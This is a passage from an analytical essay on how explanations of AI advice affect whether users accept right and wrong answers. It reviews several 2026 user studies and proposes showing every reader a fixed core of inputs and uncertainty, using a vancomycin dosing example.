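Where no proof is available, a system can at least present reasons on both sides. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They asked high school graduates to judge answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which most participants could not solve. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. Each participant judged four right and four wrong answers and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

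The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer, and each of the others also saw either the full trace, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. Other language models wrote the summaries and arguments. The last two columns of the table show sensitivity and response bias, calculated from the pooled rates.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
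|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

People who saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, and they accepted more right answers than people who saw only the answer. Palod and colleagues conclude that this two-sided explanation was the only one that improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

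The sensitivity figures do not support the word "only". People shown full traces distinguished right from wrong answers about as well as people shown arguments on both sides, but they were more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. People shown arguments on both sides were about as willing to accept an answer as people given no explanation. That is an advantage if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

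All of these differences could be due to chance. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points for the difference between two groups' acceptance rates and about 0.5 for a difference in d'. Palod and colleagues give no significance tests with these results.

The paper's main measure, false trust, is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so it differs from overreliance. False trust was lowest with arguments on both sides (40.9%) and highest with the answer alone (47.3%). The introduction states that traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust compared with no explanation, but in the results both had lower rates than the answer alone (41.9% for traces and 43.9% for one-sided arguments).

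Before seeing each answer, participants also said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements at each level of familiarity, with false trust in brackets.

| What people saw | Knew the solution | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0 (29.2) | 47.4 (51.0) | 46.7 (54.3) |
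| Reasoning trace | 63.6 (33.3) | 61.7 (41.3) | 58.9 (43.9) |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2 (21.4) | 51.8 (44.9) | 57.0 (48.1) |
| Argument for the answer | 76.9 (33.3) | 61.0 (37.3) | 51.2 (53.6) |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5 (28.6) | 64.0 (35.7) | 56.7 (45.9) |

These figures are only weak evidence for tailoring explanations to what people know, because some of the percentages must rest on very few responses. A figure of 61.5%, for example, would fit 8 correct judgements out of 13, or 16 out of 26. Familiarity was also self-reported, and people who said they knew the solution still misjudged one answer in five when they saw no explanation. With those limits, the figures might support giving no explanation or a short summary to people who know the subject, and arguments on both sides to people who partly know it. For people who could not solve the problem, full traces did slightly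 better than arguments on both sides.

Participants found 43.5% of the reasoning traces unhelpful, and they correctly judged 66.7% of the answers that came with those traces. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly only 55.8% of the time. A muddled trace may be a useful warning, and a system that rewrites every trace clearly for its reader would remove it. However, participants rated the traces after judging the answers, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong.

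### Evidence beside the advice

Users can check an AI system's explanation only if they can also see the material behind it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of them wrong. Everyone saw the verdict and a certainty percentage, and could open two evidence documents on the same page. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of why the system was certain or uncertain. For each claim, participants chose either to use the verdict or to do more research.

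Participants used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, with no significant difference between the groups. If "do more research" is counted as a rejection, d' is about 1.0 in all three groups. This is an approximation, because someone may believe a verdict and still want to read more before publishing it.

The written explanations led people to read less of the evidence. Without one, 83% of people opened all of it, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that had one. Those who read less did not make noticeably worse decisions, so the explanations may have saved them time. But everyone had access to the evidence, so the experiment did not test how much the evidence itself helped, or how people would have done with only the explanation. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints this experiment, so the two publications count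 as one study.

Where documents are placed probably affects whether people open them. Across all groups, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10–28% of people clicked on links to outside sources, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

The users who most need the evidence may not see it if they have to open it, even when it is on the same page. Participants who trusted the system more followed its verdicts more often and used the evidence less (a correlation of −0.29). This is a reason to show the most important facts without requiring a click.

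Participants used 62.6% of the verdicts with a certainty above 50% and 46.5% of the others, although the researchers had balanced the claims so that both groups were right equally often. A certainty figure can help people detect errors only if the system is wrong more often when the figure is low. Some participants also treated statistics in the documents as a sign of a respectable source, although the researchers had removed all information about sources.

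### General warnings and split advice

A simpler option is to tell users about the system's weaknesses before they start. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, did this with 418 lay people in the UK, who rated an AI system's predictions about 15 skin lesions. One group saw no example predictions in the introduction. Another saw a confident and an unconfident example, and a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction. Three more groups saw examples without the demonstration.

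The group that learned about the limitations trusted individual predictions more than the group with no examples (73 versus 67 out of 100). The difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for personal characteristics. People may have taken the disclosure as a sign of honesty, or the extra information may have made the system feel more familiar. The demonstration may not have caused the difference, because the group that saw the same mix of examples without it did not differ significantly from either of the other two groups.

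Ventura and colleagues also compared people's trust with the system's performance on the cases they saw. Disclosure had inconsistent effects on how closely the two matched, and the match did not improve over the 15 cases. The study measured trust ratings, so it does not show whether anyone accepted fewer wrong predictions or rejected more correct ones.

Such warnings probably help little. A warning that is the same for every case can make people more or less suspicious overall, but it raises sensitivity only if it helps them recognise the risky cases. "The program may use a wrong weight" applies to every patient, whereas "Weight: 60 kg (default)" identifies the patients whose weight is missing from the record.

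In an experiment on used-car prices, Mishra and colleagues showed some people separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications. The researchers expected people to check more closely when the verdicts disagreed, but showing the verdicts in those cases changed almost nothing. When the verdicts agreed, showing them raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% but lowered rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%.

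Participants had no good reason to find agreement among the separate verdicts reassuring, because one language model had produced them all and the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether they agreed or not. The dosing program could give the same false reassurance, because the low filtering rate and the high predicted exposure appear to support each other but both come from the same wrong weight.

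Written explanations had a milder effect in this experiment. They raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Rejection of wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, but this change was not significant. Together, these changes add about three correct decisions per 100 when the advice is right 75% of the time. The results do not show that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad, because they did not raise acceptance significantly more for correct advice than for wrong advice.

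Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the system's separate verdicts only when they conflict, stating what a conflict implies about the system's reliability, and explaining the conflict instead of arguing for each verdict. These are proposals, and they would work only in a system whose errors are more common when its verdicts conflict.

### A fixed core for every reader

These results suggest that a system could tailor explanations without hiding faults by showing everyone the same core of evidence, assumptions and uncertainty, and adapting only the wording and any added detail. This too is a proposal, since none of these experiments compared this design with a fully tailored explanation.

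The difficult part is deciding what belongs in the core. Wallis and Shortliffe's program selected steps by the reader's expertise. A fixed core would select them by their effect on the advice: a value belongs in it if a plausible change to that value would change the recommendation. General knowledge, such as how vancomycin leaves the body, can stay in the part that varies. For the vancomycin dose, the core might look like this:

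| Item | Pharmacist's wording | Patient's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 60 kg (default, none found in record) | We assumed that you weigh 60 kg because we could not find your weight. |
| Blood test | Creatinine 150 µmol/L, Monday | Your kidney test on Monday gave a reading of 150, which is high. |
| Kidney function | Estimated filtering rate: about half of normal | We estimate that your kidneys are working at about half the normal rate. |
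| Predicted exposure | 800 mg·h/L on 2,000 mg a day (target 400–600) | The usual dose would probably leave too much of the drug in your blood (800, when the target is 400 to 600). |
| Uncertainty | Estimate unreliable if creatinine is changing | This may be wrong if your kidneys have got better or worse since Monday. |

Both readers can now see the wrong weight. Suppose each has a 60% chance of noticing it, the patient because he knows what he weighs and the pharmacist because of the word "default". If they notice independently, the chance that at least one does is 84%. It was 24% with the separate versions described earlier, where the pharmacist had a 20% chance of catching the fault and the patient 5%. They can also discuss the same figure.

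Whether the core improves detection on average depends on how carefully people read it. If it always contains the faulty value, pharmacists would detect more faults with it than with their tailored version, provided they recognise more than 62% of the faults displayed. That threshold falls to 46% if half of all faults are in the filtering rate. Calculation can't establish how many faults pharmacists would recognise, but an experiment with planted errors could.

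Adapting the wording still carries some risk, because a language model that rewrites the core for a patient might change "default" to "estimated" or drop the line. A safer system would fill fixed sentences with the stored values and let the language model write only the additional detail. Software could then check that every value appears in every version. A wrong formula would still be hard to see, so the core should name the formula as well as its inputs.

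The core could also increase false rejections. A patient who weighs 62 kg might distrust a correct dose because the program assumed 60, although the difference would change the dose by only about 40 mg. A figure of 800 against a target of 400 to 600 may alarm patients even when the recommended dose corrects it. A test of the design would have to include enough correct advice to measure how often patients reject it.

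### A list of what the explanation leaves out

If the system does leave steps out, it can list them. The pharmacist's version might end with the line "Not shown: estimated filtering rate (from age, sex, weight and creatinine)." The pharmacist would then know that a step is missing and could open it.

How much the list helps depends on how often people open its items. In the earlier detection model, the chance that the pharmacist opens the faulty step replaces v, the chance that the explanation shows the fault. If that chance is 25%, about the rate at which people clicked on outside links in some earlier studies, the detection rate is 37.5%. If it is 64%, the share of participants in the fact-checking experiment who opened everything, the detection rate is about 65%. Both are better than the 20% without a list, but only the second is better than the 50% for a full explanation that people skim.

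Labelling the step "Weight used: 60 kg" instead of "Details of the calculation" could let users see the error in the list without opening the step. The program could also put the most influential omissions first, since users would skim a list of 20 in no particular order. Weight should come near the top, because changing it from 60 kg to 100 kg would raise the recommended dose from 1,250 mg a day to about 2,080 mg.

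The list should do little harm when the advice is correct, because it adds no argument for or against the dose, but this is only an expectation. The fact-checking experiment tested evidence that people could open, not a list of missing steps, and all its participants knew the evidence was there.

### A user model that the user can see and correct

A system could also show users why it chose a particular version and let them change it, with a note such as "Written for a patient, because you have not used technical terms. Change this." Users of Wallis and Shortliffe's prototype could already change their rating, but they had entered it themselves. Visibility matters more when the system infers the user model, because the user may not know the model exists.

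In the earlier example, the system gave 6 of 30 experts the novice version, which lowered the experts' average detection rate for a fault in step 4 from 90% to 76%. If three of the six noticed the label and corrected it, the average would rise to 83%. The correction could also carry over to later sessions, so those three would not keep receiving the wrong version.

Letting users correct the system's model of them works less well for people who overestimate themselves, as many did in the experiment by He and colleagues. A novice who changes "patient" to "expert" would lose the plain sentences and gain figures they cannot interpret. Offering a choice of versions would avoid this problem because users would not have to rate their own knowledge. A pharmacist could press a button marked "See the patient's version" to find the filtering rate and still be classified as a pharmacist.

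The screen should keep facts about the reader apart from facts about the case. If the patient corrects his weight, the program has to recalculate the dose, or at least alert the pharmacist. If he says he is a retired nurse, only the explanation should change. A system that stored both kinds of facts in one profile might respond to the corrected weight by rewriting its explanation of the same wrong dose.

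None of the experiments described here tested whether people who can correct a user model catch more wrong advice. A simple experiment could do so by deliberately giving some participants the wrong version, letting half of them see and change it, and scoring their responses to right and wrong advice separately.

### The objection from reading time

All of these designs put more on the screen, and people short of time may skip it. Suppose a pharmacist reviews 60 doses a day and a fixed core adds 10 seconds to each, or 10 minutes a day. If one dose in 50 is wrong and the core raises the detection rate from 46% to 60%, the pharmacist catches about one extra error every six days, for about an hour of added reading. That seems worthwhile for a dangerous drug. If only one dose in 500 is wrong, catching each extra error takes about ten hours of reading, and the pharmacist may stop reading the core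 long before finding one.

The maze experiments support part of this objection. A core written in dense paragraphs could fail as the written directions did, but a short table listing each value with its source and date would be quicker to check. In another of the experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues paid people either 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze they got right, and overreliance was lower with the larger bonus. A hospital that judges its pharmacists by how many doses they approve per hour gives them an incentive to ignore even a well-designed display.

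The system could save time by adapting the display to the case instead of the reader. It could show the core in small type when every input is recent and comes from the record, and enlarge any value that is old, missing or unusual. Pharmacists and patients would then see the same values enlarged. A wrong value that looks normal, such as a mistyped weight of 70 kg, would not be enlarged for anyone, but the patient could still see and correct it.
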